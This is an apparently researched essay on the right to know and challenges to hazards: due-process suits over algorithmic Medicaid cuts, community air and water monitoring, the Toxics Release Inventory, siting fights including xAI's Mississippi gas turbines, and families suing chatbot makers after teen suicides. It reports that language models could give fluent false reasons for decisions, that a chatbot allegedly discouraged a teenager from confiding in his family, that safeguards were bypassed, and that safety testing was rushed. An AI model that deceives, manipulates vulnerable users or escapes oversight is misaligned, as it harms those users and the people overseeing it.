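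Suing in federal court has also become harder in some states. Gillian Filyaw lost Medicaid coverage in Nebraska in 2024 and sued, arguing that the notice was defective. A federal appeals court threw out the suit in August 2025. Federal courts can generally order state officials only to stop ongoing violations, and the court held that the violation was over once the state had ended her coverage (ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*). The same court covers Arkansas, so a case like Jacobs's would probably be harder to win there now. Filyaw asked the Supreme Court to take the case in *Filyaw v. Corsi* (2026).

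Opponents of a newer algorithm that cuts home care in Nebraska have sued in state court, where that ruling isn't binding. The National Health Law Program brought the case with local lawyers and TechTonic Justice, which De Liban founded.

Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that states are giving AI more of this work, partly because stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks begin in 2027. It helped Jacobs that Arkansas officials couldn't explain their algorithm. Language models could weaken that protection because they can write a fluent reason for any cut, whether or not it was the real one. Courts would need to ask whether the stated reason produced the decision, which means looking at records and tests of the system as well as the letter explaining the cut.

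Due process binds governments, not private employers or insurers. Disability discrimination law does cover private employers, and people have begun to use it against hiring software. In March 2025 the ACLU and its partners filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and the video interview company HireVue on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who was not promoted. The complaint alleged that an automated interview had disadvantaged her, that Intuit had refused her request for human captioning, and that her feedback had advised her to practise "active listening". HireVue replied that Intuit had not used HireVue's AI assessment. An applicant can't easily tell who is right, because a private company doesn't owe her the kind of explanation that Arkansas owed Jacobs.

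Derek Mobley's suit against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, has gone further. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says companies using the software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 a federal judge allowed him to pursue claims of race, age and disability discrimination against Workday itself, although Workday says its customers make the hiring decisions. In May 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 and over join the case, but only on the age claim. It is harder to show statistically that software rejects disabled people as a group, because disabilities vary so much and many applicants never disclose them to employers. Applicants who sue still have to prove discrimination, whereas Jacobs only had to show that the state had not explained itself.

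## Neighbours' measurements and the right to know

Arkansas had to explain its decision to Ethel Jacobs because it was cutting a benefit she already received. A chemical plant has no similar duty to write to the people who live beside it, so neighbours who wanted to know what was in their air or water have had to measure it themselves or win laws that make companies publish the information.

### Leukaemia in Woburn

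In 1972 a doctor diagnosed leukaemia in Jimmy Anderson, a three-year-old from Woburn, Massachusetts. His mother, Anne, kept meeting other families from her side of town whose children had the disease, and came to suspect the tap water, which smelled and tasted bad. State officials told her they could not test it at one person's request. In 1979 police found barrels of industrial waste near the two wells that supplied her neighbourhood, and the state tested the wells and closed them. They contained 267 parts per billion of trichloroethylene (TCE), a degreaser, and 21 of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, according to *Modeled exposure to tetrachloroethylene-contaminated drinking water and the occurrence of birth defects*. The federal limit for each is now 5 parts per billion.

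That autumn Anderson's minister, Bruce Young, used the local newspaper to ask affected families to come forward. He and Anderson plotted 12 cases on a map, six of them close together, and her son's doctor alerted federal health officials. Investigators confirmed in 1981 that Woburn had 12 cases in a decade, compared with the 5.3 or so they would have expected. They could not link the cases to the water, partly because nobody had tested it for these chemicals before 1979.

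Phil Brown, a sociologist who studied the town, coined the term popular epidemiology for this kind of work. In Discover's *The Lifesaving Work of the Man Behind "A Civil Action"*, he defines it as laypeople working with scientists to study the distribution and causes of illnesses.

Chance alone can produce twelve cases of a rare disease where about five were expected. If 1,000 towns each expected 5.3 cases in a decade, about eight of them would have 12 or more by luck, and those are the towns where parents would start mapping cases. Researchers can learn more by checking whether the sick children drank more of the suspect water than the healthy ones did.

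Steven Lagakos and Marvin Zelen, two Harvard biostatisticians who had heard the families' story, set out to answer that. About 300 volunteers phoned thousands of households to ask about pregnancies and children's illnesses, and the researchers matched the answers to estimates of how much well water had reached each part of town each year. On average, the children with leukaemia had got 21 percent of their water from the two wells, while the other children had got 9.5 percent. Critics objected that volunteers who blamed the wells might have heard what they expected to hear.

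Later studies only partly supported the results that the Harvard researchers published in 1986, which also showed more birth defects of certain kinds among babies exposed before birth. *Modeled exposure* reports that a follow-up also found a higher rate of some defects in Woburn, but attributed it to differences in how thoroughly investigators had found cases there and in the comparison population. Defects were also about as common after the wells closed as before. But a 1995 study in New Jersey linked TCE in drinking water to cleft lips and palates, so the families' suspicion was reasonable.

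The state compared 19 of the children who had leukaemia with healthy children from the town. Mothers who had probably drunk water from the wells while pregnant had about eight times the odds of having a child with leukaemia, but with so few cases the true figure could have been from 0.7 to 95 times. The risk did not seem to depend on how much of the water the children themselves had drunk. The comparison was not an independent test of the Harvard result, because most of the sick children were in both studies.

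The magazine *Harvard Public Health* describes Woburn as one of only two confirmed residential cancer clusters in the United States. Discover's *An Epidemiologist's Nightmare* argues that a person can sympathise with the families and still doubt that there was an outbreak. I think both views are defensible, because confirming that a town had too many cases doesn't establish what caused them.

The residents got results without a firm answer about leukaemia. The state closed the wells because of the chemicals in them, long before anyone had studied their effects. Eight families sued two companies, and one of them, W. R. Grace, settled in 1986 for about $8 million. Brown's *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination* examines how residents and professionals differ over the statistical significance they expect. It makes sense for a parent to act on weaker evidence than an epidemiologist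 would, because a parent who wrongly trusts the water may lose a child, which is worse than publishing a paper that wrongly blames a chemical.

### Air in a bucket

Woburn's wells could be tested at any time, but polluted air blows away. Residents near refineries complained that officials sampled the air only after somebody reported a smell, and arrived hours after the worst had gone.

In the 1990s Edward Masry, the lawyer who worked with Erin Brockovich, pioneered a cheap air sampler made from an ordinary bucket fitted with a pipe and a plastic bag, according to Sierra Club's *Air So Dirty You Can Catch It in a Bucket*. Ottinger, in *The Untapped Promise of Citizen Science for Environmental Policy*, describes a Louisiana woman who wakes at 2 a.m. to the glare and smell of a flare at the plant next door. She pumps the air out of the bucket, opens a valve so that outside air rushes into the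 bag, and posts the bag to a laboratory in the morning. By 2015 a bucket cost about $75, while the steel canisters that professionals use cost about $2,000. Groups that sample this way call themselves bucket brigades.

Regulators and companies said that the samples gave a skewed picture. They had a point, because a bucket takes in air for about five minutes and people use it when the air smells worst. Suppose a release raises benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 1 part per billion to 300 for half an hour. A bucket sample taken during the release will show 300, while the average for the day will be about 7. Both figures are right, but the average is a better guide to cancer risk, which builds up over years, while the sample better explains why people woke up with headaches. A monitor that runs for one day in six, as many official ones do, could miss the release altogether.

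Ottinger argues in *Buckets of Resistance* that official standards both helped and hurt the brigades. Because residents followed standard procedures, experts had to take their results seriously as chemistry. But experts judged air quality by long-term averages, so they could still dismiss the results as irrelevant to it. *Citizen Engineers at the Fenceline*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that community groups responded by arguing that if five-minute samples were too short, somebody ought to measure continuously. Federal rules now require refineries to monitor benzene at their boundaries, and California requires much more. Marathon's Los Angeles refinery continuously monitors more than 15 pollutants, while its Louisiana refinery monitors only benzene at the boundary (Alexander, 2026, *Louisiana communities are left in the dark on toxic air*).

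Louisiana has instead restricted what residents can do with their data. In 2024, after community groups won federal grants to monitor the air, the state passed a law that industry groups had helped draft. The Environmental Law Institute's *Louisiana's Law Targets Community Air Monitoring* explains that anyone collecting data to allege a violation must use federally approved methods instead of cheaper sensors. The penalties reach $32,500 a day, plus $1 million for intentional violations, according to Floodlight's *Environmental groups sue over Louisiana's ban on community air monitoring*.

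The law's supporters say that the public needs accurate information, and a faulty sensor could lead people to accuse a plant unfairly. The head of the Louisiana Chemical Association told NPR, in *Community groups say Louisiana is trying to stop them* (2025), that the law doesn't stop groups from collecting or sharing data. But Kimbrelle Kyereh, who lives a few hundred feet from chemical storage tanks, stopped sampling her yard because of the law, and another group took its results off its website. When six groups sued in May 2025, claiming that the law violated their right to free speech, the state had not fined any of them. Alexander also found that ten of Louisiana's 25 biggest industrial air polluters have no public monitor within five miles. If accuracy were the state's main concern, it would also measure ethylene oxide, chloroprene and formaldehyde, which account for most of the cancer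 risk from the air in its industrial corridor, but it does not monitor them at all.

Ohio went further in its 2025 budget. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, the state's environmental agency could not rely on community data in permit decisions unless the polluter asked it to. Neighbours therefore could not use their readings against a plant, though the plant could use them when they were favourable. On 14 October 2026 a judge struck down the restrictions, along with the repeal of a rule that let residents sue over air pollution. Zuckerman (2026) reports in *Courts block Ohio Republicans from killing a clean air law* that the judge did so because a bill in Ohio may cover only one subject. Legislators could presumably try to pass the measures again in a separate bill.

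Some campaigners have responded by using instruments that are hard to dismiss. In August 2026 the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), whose lawyers also represent the Louisiana groups, took 24-hour samples on five days at three homes in Port Neches and Groves, Texas. Average levels of ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer, were 172, 75 and 50 parts per trillion. Over a lifetime, breathing 11 parts per trillion would give one person in 10,000 cancer, the highest risk that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers acceptable. At one home, researchers from Johns Hopkins University and a private laboratory ran three other kinds of analyser, which gave similar readings. Five days of samples in August can't establish anybody's lifetime exposure, but the results are a good reason to measure for a year. Unlike bucket sampling, this equipment needed university scientists and foundation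 money.

Even official approval of residents' monitoring doesn't guarantee cleaner air. A 2017 California law funds monitoring and lets selected communities help write plans to cut pollution. More than three years later, Grist reported that residents had no recourse if a plan failed. UC Davis' *CA Clean Air Law Making Strides in Overburdened Neighborhoods* describes a later study that found progress, including emission cuts.

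### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company with a similar plant in West Virginia. Campaigners had already won laws in several American states and cities that gave workers or residents a right to know about hazardous chemicals. After Bhopal, Congress passed a national law, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which created the Toxics Release Inventory.

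A plant in a covered industry must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical in a year, usually 25,000 pounds if it makes or processes the chemical and 10,000 pounds if it uses it in other ways. It reports how much it released into the air, water and land, and how much it recycled, treated or sent elsewhere. Anybody can look up a plant on a map. The list began with just over 300 chemicals and had grown to 827 by 2022, when 21,752 plants reported releasing 3.3 billion pounds, according to E&E News. Mines and power stations joined in 1998. Plants report by July for the previous year. The EPA publishes preliminary figures within weeks, corrects them in the autumn and adds its own analysis the following year.

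The law did not require companies to pollute less, so whether it led them to do so depended on who read the figures. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, tested whether journalists and investors read them when the EPA first published them in June 1989. The more pollution a company had released, the more likely journalists were to write about it. For investors, Hamilton used an event study, which compares how a company's shares moved on a given day with how they would normally have moved, given the market as a whole. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the figures came out.

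A loss that size matters little to a company worth billions, and the evidence for it may be weaker than it looks. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) points out that the companies' figures all came out at once. Other news that day could have lowered many chemical shares together, so each fall can't be counted as separate evidence. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant effect on oil companies. The correction covered only that industry, so Hamilton's result may still hold for others.

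### Whether pollution fell

Reported releases fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994, and officials credited the inventory. Nobody had tracked toxic releases before 1987, so there is no earlier trend for comparison. Bui looked for other causes at oil refineries, which had reported some of the largest cuts. The refineries really had become cleaner, and not by switching to unlisted chemicals. But much of the improvement was a by-product of ordinary regulation. Equipment that a refinery installs to meet limits on smog-forming gases also catches toxic ones, and toxic releases were lower where those limits were stricter.

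Refineries also released less toxic pollution for their size in states that had set their own goals for reducing it. Bui concluded that the inventory probably worked mainly through state and local governments, which used the figures to write tougher rules. This seems more plausible to me than the share-price explanation, because a state can keep up the pressure for years after investors' one-day reaction.

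EPA's *Trends in Releases* shows that chemical releases fell by 21 percent from 2013 to 2022, with the largest contribution from metal mines, which disposed of less waste on land. In August 2025 the agency headlined its next analysis *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives*, but Borst (2025) reported for E&E News that releases had risen by 2 percent in the latest year, from 3.28 to 3.35 billion pounds.

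### What the figures leave out

Companies report their own numbers, and the law lets them estimate releases instead of measuring them. Bui found many errors in the data, some possibly more serious than typing mistakes. Hamilton and a colleague later compared the inventory with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the readings. In 2023 researchers from Johns Hopkins drove a mobile laboratory through Louisiana's industrial corridor and found that cancer risks in some places were far higher than the EPA's figures.

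Some reductions also happened only on paper. A plant can change the formula it uses to estimate its releases, reclassify waste as recycled, or cut its use of a chemical to just below the reporting threshold and stop reporting it. Releases also fall when a plant makes less.

A total in pounds is also a poor guide to danger. If a plant cuts its ammonia releases by 100,000 pounds and raises its ethylene oxide releases by 1,000, its total falls but its neighbours' risk of cancer rises. The EPA has for decades published estimates of cancer risk from air pollution that help with this problem. *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reports that none had appeared in 2026 by mid-August.

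Finally, residents need some way to use what they learn. Bui and a colleague found that the figures had no clear effect on house prices in Massachusetts, which suggests that buyers ignored them or already knew which areas were polluted. Sanders found that households did respond when the EPA published data on more industries. Such a response can hurt residents by lowering the value of their homes and letting the plant buy land more cheaply. Press coverage is also uneven. *Press and Leaks* (Campa 2012) studied 25,523 plants and found that those with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions, so a plant in a county that has lost its newspaper probably faces less public pressure over the same figures.

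AI developers describe their own hazards publicly in system cards, as plants do in the inventory, but the cards have no common form. Plants report the same chemicals in the same units by the same date, so a reporter can rank every plant in a county. In its system card of September 2026, Anthropic instead measures its models against thresholds that it wrote itself. Developers have also decided which models get a card. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model. California's law now requires a report with each new frontier model. Incident reports under that law are less like the inventory, because they go to a state office that will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. The AI Incident Database names companies, but it relies mostly on news stories and so misses incidents that journalists don't hear about. Outside evaluators such as METR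 come closest to the bucket brigades, but METR needed Anthropic's permission to test the company's model before release, whereas residents can sample the air from their own yards.

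## Fights over where hazards are placed, from landfills to AI data centres

Residents can sample the air beside a refinery after it is built, but to keep one out they have to object earlier, when the company applies for a permit. The company can't legally build without the permit, and delay costs it money, so opposition from a few hundred people at a public hearing can be a concern even for a multinational.

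A permit board usually considers only whether a proposed plant would stay within legal limits, and if it would, the board generally has to approve it. If a neighbourhood already has nine factories that comply with their permits, a tenth that can also comply will probably be approved, even though nobody decided that the neighbourhood should have ten. Much of the environmental justice movement's legal work has been aimed at making officials consider the combined effect of all the factories in a neighbourhood.

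### Warren County

In 1978 a contractor secretly sprayed oil containing PCBs along some 240 miles of North Carolina's roads. The state chose to bury the contaminated soil at a site in Warren County where the groundwater lay close to the surface. Federal rules called for 50 feet between a PCB landfill and the groundwater, but the EPA waived the requirement. Residents sued and lost, and protests in 1982 that led to mass arrests did not stop the trucks carrying the soil. The governor promised to detoxify the soil once a method was available. The state finished doing so in 2003, at a cost of about $18 million.

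The protest had more effect elsewhere. After police arrested Walter Fauntroy, the District of Columbia's delegate in Congress, he asked the GAO, Congress's auditor, to look at other landfills. The GAO reported in 1983 that three of the four large hazardous waste landfills in eight southeastern states were in mostly Black communities.

In 1987 the United Church of Christ, which had helped organise the protests, published *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States*, a national study that compared areas by postal code. Racial minorities made up an average of 12 percent of the population in areas without a commercial hazardous waste facility and 24 percent in areas with one. The figure was 38 percent in areas with two or more, or with one of the country's five largest landfills. Race predicted the location of the facilities better than household income or house prices did.

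Critics made two serious objections to the original study. It used postal codes, which cover large areas, and a 1994 study that used smaller census tracts found no clear racial difference. The original study also couldn't show whether companies had chosen minority neighbourhoods or whether poorer people had moved in afterwards because homes near a dump were cheap. Mohai and Saha answered the second objection in *Which Came First, People or Pollution?* (2015), which followed neighbourhoods over several decades. They found strong evidence that companies had put facilities where minority residents already lived, and that later population changes mostly continued trends that had begun before the facilities arrived.

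### Orders, complaints and lawsuits

The 1994 presidential order on minority and low-income communities stated that it created no right enforceable in court, so residents could quote it at a hearing but couldn't sue over it. President Trump revoked it simply by issuing another order, and by the end of March 2025 the EPA had announced that it would close its environmental justice offices.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 looked stronger. It forbids racial discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, including the state agencies that issue permits. The EPA's regulations under Title VI also covered decisions with unequal effects, whatever the intention. Residents could complain to the EPA or go to court.

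The EPA was slow to resolve complaints. In 1992 residents of Flint, Michigan, complained about a permit for a wood-burning power station. The EPA ruled in January 2017 that the state had treated Black residents worse than white ones during the permit process. By then the power station had been running for about two decades.

A court challenge succeeded once, but only for five days. Waterfront South, a mostly Black and Hispanic part of Camden, New Jersey, already had a sewage works and a waste incinerator when a cement company won permits to grind slag there. In April 2001 a federal judge, Stephen Orlofsky, blocked the plant. He found that the state had checked the plant's dust against the federal limit but ignored the residents' existing health problems and the thousands of diesel trucks that would serve the plant.

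Five days later the Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval*, a case about Alabama's refusal to give driving tests in any language but English. The court held, five to four, that private people can sue over intentional discrimination but not to enforce the regulations on unequal effects. Intentional discrimination is very hard to prove when a company can say it chose the land because it was cheap and close to a highway. That December, an appeals court overturned Orlofsky's order. The complaints procedure remained, but in April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing rules about unequal effects.

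### New Jersey's law

In 2020 New Jersey passed a law that deals directly with the Camden problem. It covers eight kinds of facility, including landfills, scrapyards, incinerators and large sources of air pollution such as power plants.

The department first asks whether the site is in an "overburdened community". *River Network's *Environmental Justice Law (SB 232)** gives the three thresholds, any one of which is enough for a census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people:

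- at least 35 percent of households have low incomes
- at least 40 percent of residents belong to a racial minority or a state-recognised tribe
- at least 40 percent of households have limited English

The applicant then has to write an impact statement and hold a public hearing. The department must wait at least 45 days after the hearing before deciding, according to Justia's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023).

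The department then adds up the burdens the neighbourhood already bears, a total that the Camden permits left out. Its 2023 rules list 26 "stressors", which include polluted air, traffic, contaminated land and lead in old houses, as well as social conditions such as unemployment. For each one, the department checks whether the neighbourhood is worse off than the typical area in the county or the state that isn't overburdened. If a neighbourhood is worse off on 15 of the 26 measures and the typical area on ten, the neighbourhood already has more than its share, and the department has to ask whether the new plant would add to that burden.

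New Jersey's environment department must refuse a permit for a new plant if it would contribute to an overburdened community bearing greater environmental and health burdens than other communities. Beveridge & Diamond's *New Jersey EJ Rules Withstand Judicial Review* explains that the department can make an exception if the plant serves a "compelling public interest" in the community. Jobs and tax revenue don't count as such an interest. An existing plant that wants to expand, or to renew its permit, faces extra conditions instead of a refusal.

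The best-documented decision is the approval of a standby power plant for Newark's sewage authority, which spilled hundreds of millions of gallons of untreated sewage when Hurricane Sandy cut its electricity in 2012. Residents of the neighbouring Ironbound opposed another source of fumes. After four years, in July 2024, the department approved the plant with 11 conditions, including a report on environmental justice every six months, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Environmental Justice Is Here to Stay in New Jersey*. The department acted under an interim order that predated the 2023 rules. One approval is weak evidence of how strict the law is, since a company that expects to be refused may never apply.

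Scrap metal recyclers and other businesses challenged New Jersey's environmental justice rules, but an appeals court upheld them in January 2026 (Rivard 2026, *Court upholds New Jersey's landmark environmental justice rule*). The court held that neither the state's Department of Environmental Protection nor applicants may "trade fewer pollution reductions for more jobs and tax rateables", as quoted by ESG Dive. The recyclers replied that they wanted "common sense regulations" that would let them keep contributing to the economy. The New Jersey Supreme Court has agreed to review the case. The challengers argue that the department exceeded the law by covering unpopulated land next to overburdened neighbourhoods and by treating some long-running businesses as new (Riker Danzig's *New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules*). The second complaint matters more because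 only new plants face compulsory refusal.

### What narrowed the gap in dirty air

Black Americans still breathe more fine particles, the soot and dust that damage the heart and lungs, than white Americans, but the gap has shrunk a great deal since 2000. In *What Caused Racial Disparities in Particulate Exposure to Fall?*, Currie, Voorheis and Walker (2023) linked census records to satellite-based estimates of particle levels. They compared areas that exceeded a national limit when the EPA began enforcing it in 2005 with areas that met it. They credit the Clean Air Act with more than 60 percent of the narrowing.

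The pollution limit applied everywhere and did not mention race. It helped Black residents more because a larger share of them lived in places that exceeded it. For example, if 30 percent of Black residents and 15 percent of white residents live in such places, and the limit cuts pollution there by 3 units, average exposure falls by 0.9 units for Black residents and 0.45 for white residents.

This is strong evidence that general standards did more than fights over individual sites, at least for fine particles. But these particles drift for many miles, so the study is of little use for judging a gas such as ethylene oxide, which is most concentrated next to the plant. Campaigners also influenced the standard. The EPA tightened its limits in 1997 after the American Lung Association sued to make it review the old ones.

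### The plant that moved upriver

In 1996 Shintech, a Japanese-owned maker of PVC plastic, announced plans for a $700 million complex in Convent, a mostly Black community on the Mississippi River in Louisiana that already had several chemical plants. The company promised 165 permanent jobs, and some Black residents wanted them. Others formed a group to oppose the plant and got free legal help from Tulane University's law clinic. They filed a civil rights complaint and asked the EPA to object to the plant's air permit. The agency objected on technical grounds in September 1997.

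A year later Shintech gave up on Convent and announced a smaller plant, costing about $250 million, some 30 miles upriver near Plaquemine. Shintech would buy the plant's main ingredient from the Dow Chemical complex there instead of making it. Plaquemine residents fought the permits too, but lost. In the following decade Shintech built a complex at Plaquemine that also made the ingredients.

The campaign succeeded for the people of Convent. Across Louisiana, it delayed and moved the pollution more than it prevented it, though the smaller plant meant less pollution for some years. The campaign also led business groups and the governor to attack the Tulane clinic, and in 1998 the state supreme court restricted which clients law students could represent.

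Companies seem to consider how likely residents are to fight a site before choosing it. Hamilton found that when hazardous waste companies planned to expand between 1987 and 1992, they tended to avoid places where many people voted, which Hamilton used as a sign of how readily residents would organise. If companies do choose sites this way, each local victory by a well-organised community makes less organised ones slightly more attractive to them. A general limit on emissions avoids this problem because the company faces the same rule in the next county.

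### Gas turbines for Grok

Many of these fights are now over data centres. The largest hold hundreds of thousands of chips and can use as much electricity as a city. When the grid can't supply it quickly enough, some developers burn gas on site.

Elon Musk's company xAI opened its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in 2024 near Boxtown, a historically Black community, and ran gas turbines without air permits, saying they were temporary. After protests, the county granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. For its second data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, less than ten miles from the first site. There is no proof that opposition in Memphis drove this choice, and the Southaven site had previously been a power station, but placing the turbines there put their pollution under a different regulator.

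In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental department told xAI that its gas turbines needed no permit, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The civil rights organisation NAACP replied that each turbine weighed 200,000 pounds and was over 100 feet long, and that nothing about the plant was "mobile", according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026). In January 2026 the EPA ruled that such turbines do need permits, but xAI kept adding them. The number rose from 27 in the NAACP's complaint to 57 by mid-May, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

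The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters. The NAACP had to prove only that a large source of pollution was running without a permit and didn't have to prove discrimination, so *Sandoval* didn't block the suit.

The federal government took xAI's side. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's suit on national security grounds (Kolodny (2026), in *USA*), and in July it added that the head of the EPA agreed (Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*). Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October, finding that the Clean Air Act does not let the government end a citizen's suit on its own, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Earthjustice is one of the two groups representing the NAACP.

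On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and that Mississippi's advice did not bind the court. xAI's reliance on that advice is a reasonable argument for a smaller penalty, at least for the months before the EPA's ruling, but a poor one for installing another 30 turbines after that ruling. The NAACP wants up to $124,426 a day for each violation and an order to shut the unpermitted turbines down. In May it asked for an immediate shutdown, but Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, which lists developments in the case up to 30 October, includes no ruling on that request.

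### What the Southaven permit changed

xAI applied for a permit to run 41 permanent turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. Hundreds of people came to a hearing in February to oppose it. On 10 March the state's seven-member permit board approved it unanimously, at a meeting where no resident spoke in favour (Floodlight, *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*). The NAACP complained that the meeting was held on an election day, nearly three hours away from Southaven. xAI promised "lasting economic growth, job creation and technology leadership" (Mississippi Free Press, *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI's Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*, 2026).

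Pandey and Saxena's *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes a similar pattern in public agencies' use of AI, based on 22 documents about a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania, police cameras in Detroit and a surveillance law in Oakland. They argue that agencies record public comments in forms that are easy to file, such as attendance counts and themes, but leave out demands not to deploy the system at all. The documents can't show what officials privately considered, but the argument fits Southaven well. Under New Jersey's law, by contrast, the department must refuse if it finds an unfair burden.

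Even so, the permit probably made the plant cleaner. The NAACP's lawyers estimated that the 27 unpermitted turbines, which could generate 495 megawatts, might emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 3.4 tons per megawatt. According to xAI's application, the 41 permitted turbines could emit over 1,300 tons of all harmful air pollutants a year, excluding greenhouse gases. They would generate 1,200 megawatts (E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*), which works out to about 1.1 tons per megawatt. These estimates come from opposing sides and may assume different running hours, and nobody has measured the actual emissions. But the difference is large, and it helps explain why the NAACP put so much effort into a permit that would not by itself close the plant.

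The NAACP appealed against the permit in April, arguing that the Memphis area already breaks the federal limit for smog, so the state's own rules required xAI to pay for cuts at other polluters nearby. The board that had approved the permit also heard the appeal, and it upheld its decision on 10 November after two days of testimony (Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*; The Daily Memphian, *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits*).

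The same state agency is now pursuing xAI over water permits. The company merged with Musk's rocket company in February and uses the name SpaceXAI. In July, inspectors found that it had begun building on about 30 acres in Southaven without the permits meant to keep mud and chemicals out of streams. It told investors that it was cooperating and that the fines could reach $6.1 million, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). That would add 0.03 percent to the $20 billion cost of the data centre planned for the land, so a company in a hurry could sensibly treat the fines as a building cost.

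### Moratoria

Many towns have temporarily stopped taking data centre applications instead of fighting them one at a time. These moratoriums give councils time to write rules on noise, water and electricity. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025, after residents had fought off a secretive project near the city's wells. More followed in 2026, and *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) describes four that were in force in November.

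| City | Adopted | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marshalltown, Iowa | August 2026 | Four months |
| Memphis, Tennessee | 20 October 2026 | 135 days, passed 7–5 after an 18-month version tied 6–6 |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | Extended 9 November 2026 | Until 30 June 2027 |
| Boise, Idaho | 10 November 2026 | Covers "mega data centers"; the city had no applications for one |

Voters have been even keener than councils to restrict data centres. By 4 November they had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres that year, and chose tighter control in 46. Measures get onto the ballot mainly where opponents are already organised, so these results don't show how Americans as a whole view data centres. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over electricity bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental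 organisers had been fighting data centres for years.

A city's moratorium applies only within its limits. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data centre called Project Blue, which would have given it city water. The developer kept the same site, outside the city, and switched to a cooling system that uses much less water. The refusal therefore dealt with the complaint about water but not the one about electricity. The Memphis pause likewise does not apply in Southaven. Pandey and Saxena note that some governments have moved to take such decisions away from local bodies.

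Solving one complaint can also make another worse. In March 2026 technology companies promised at the White House to pay for the electricity their data centres use, in some cases by generating it themselves. This protects other customers from higher bills. But if a company generates the power by burning gas, as xAI does, people living nearby are exposed to more air pollution.

### The site and the model

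Colossus 2 exists to train and run Grok, xAI's chatbot, but an air permit only limits what comes out of the turbines. The Mississippi board has no power to ask whether Grok gives dangerous advice or what tests xAI ran before releasing it. If the NAACP wins everything it has asked for, the neighbours will breathe cleaner air, but xAI will not change how it tests its models. The same is true if xAI moves the work to another state, because people can use a trained model anywhere. The federal government did raise national security, but as a reason to end the lawsuit.

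Siting fights could still affect models indirectly by making computing power scarcer. If enough places refused data centres at once, developers would have to wait or train fewer or smaller models, which would give outside evaluators more time to study existing ones. But a shortage might also reduce testing, because a company short of chips could cut back on evaluations, which run on the same chips as training. So far most refusals have been local or temporary, and developers have been able to build elsewhere.

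A local government with land or water that a developer badly needs could require the company to publish its safety tests or let outsiders examine its models, as well as to install quieter fans. But a town council is poorly placed to judge the results, and its voters have asked for lower bills and cleaner air. Most of the people whom the company's models might harm don't live beside the data centre, so they have no say at a permit hearing.

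## Families and users who changed AI chatbots

Some chatbot users and their families have changed how companies build and release AI models. The most influential have been parents whose children died by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot. Unlike the families in Woburn, they started with a written record of what the product had done.

### Three deaths and the records

Juliana Peralta of Colorado was 13 when she died in November 2023, and Sewell Setzer of Florida was 14 when he died the following February. Both had confided in chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had started using OpenAI's ChatGPT for schoolwork, died in April 2025. The parents learned how much their children had told the chatbots by reading the saved conversations. Adam's father, Matthew Raine, printed more than 3,000 pages of his son's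 chats.

In October 2024 Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, a lawyer, sued Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. American law usually protects websites from suits over what their users post, so Garcia argued that the chatbot was a defective product. Character.AI replied that the chatbot's words were speech, which the Constitution protects. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, saying she was not ready to treat the words as speech at that stage. Companies in such cases could now have to hand over internal documents and explain themselves to a jury.

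The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025, and Juliana's parents sued Character.AI in September. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee that month. Garcia had already campaigned for a chatbot bill in California.

OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death. It told the court that he had bypassed its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. His parents allege in their complaint that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, into a week so that it could launch the model before a Google event.

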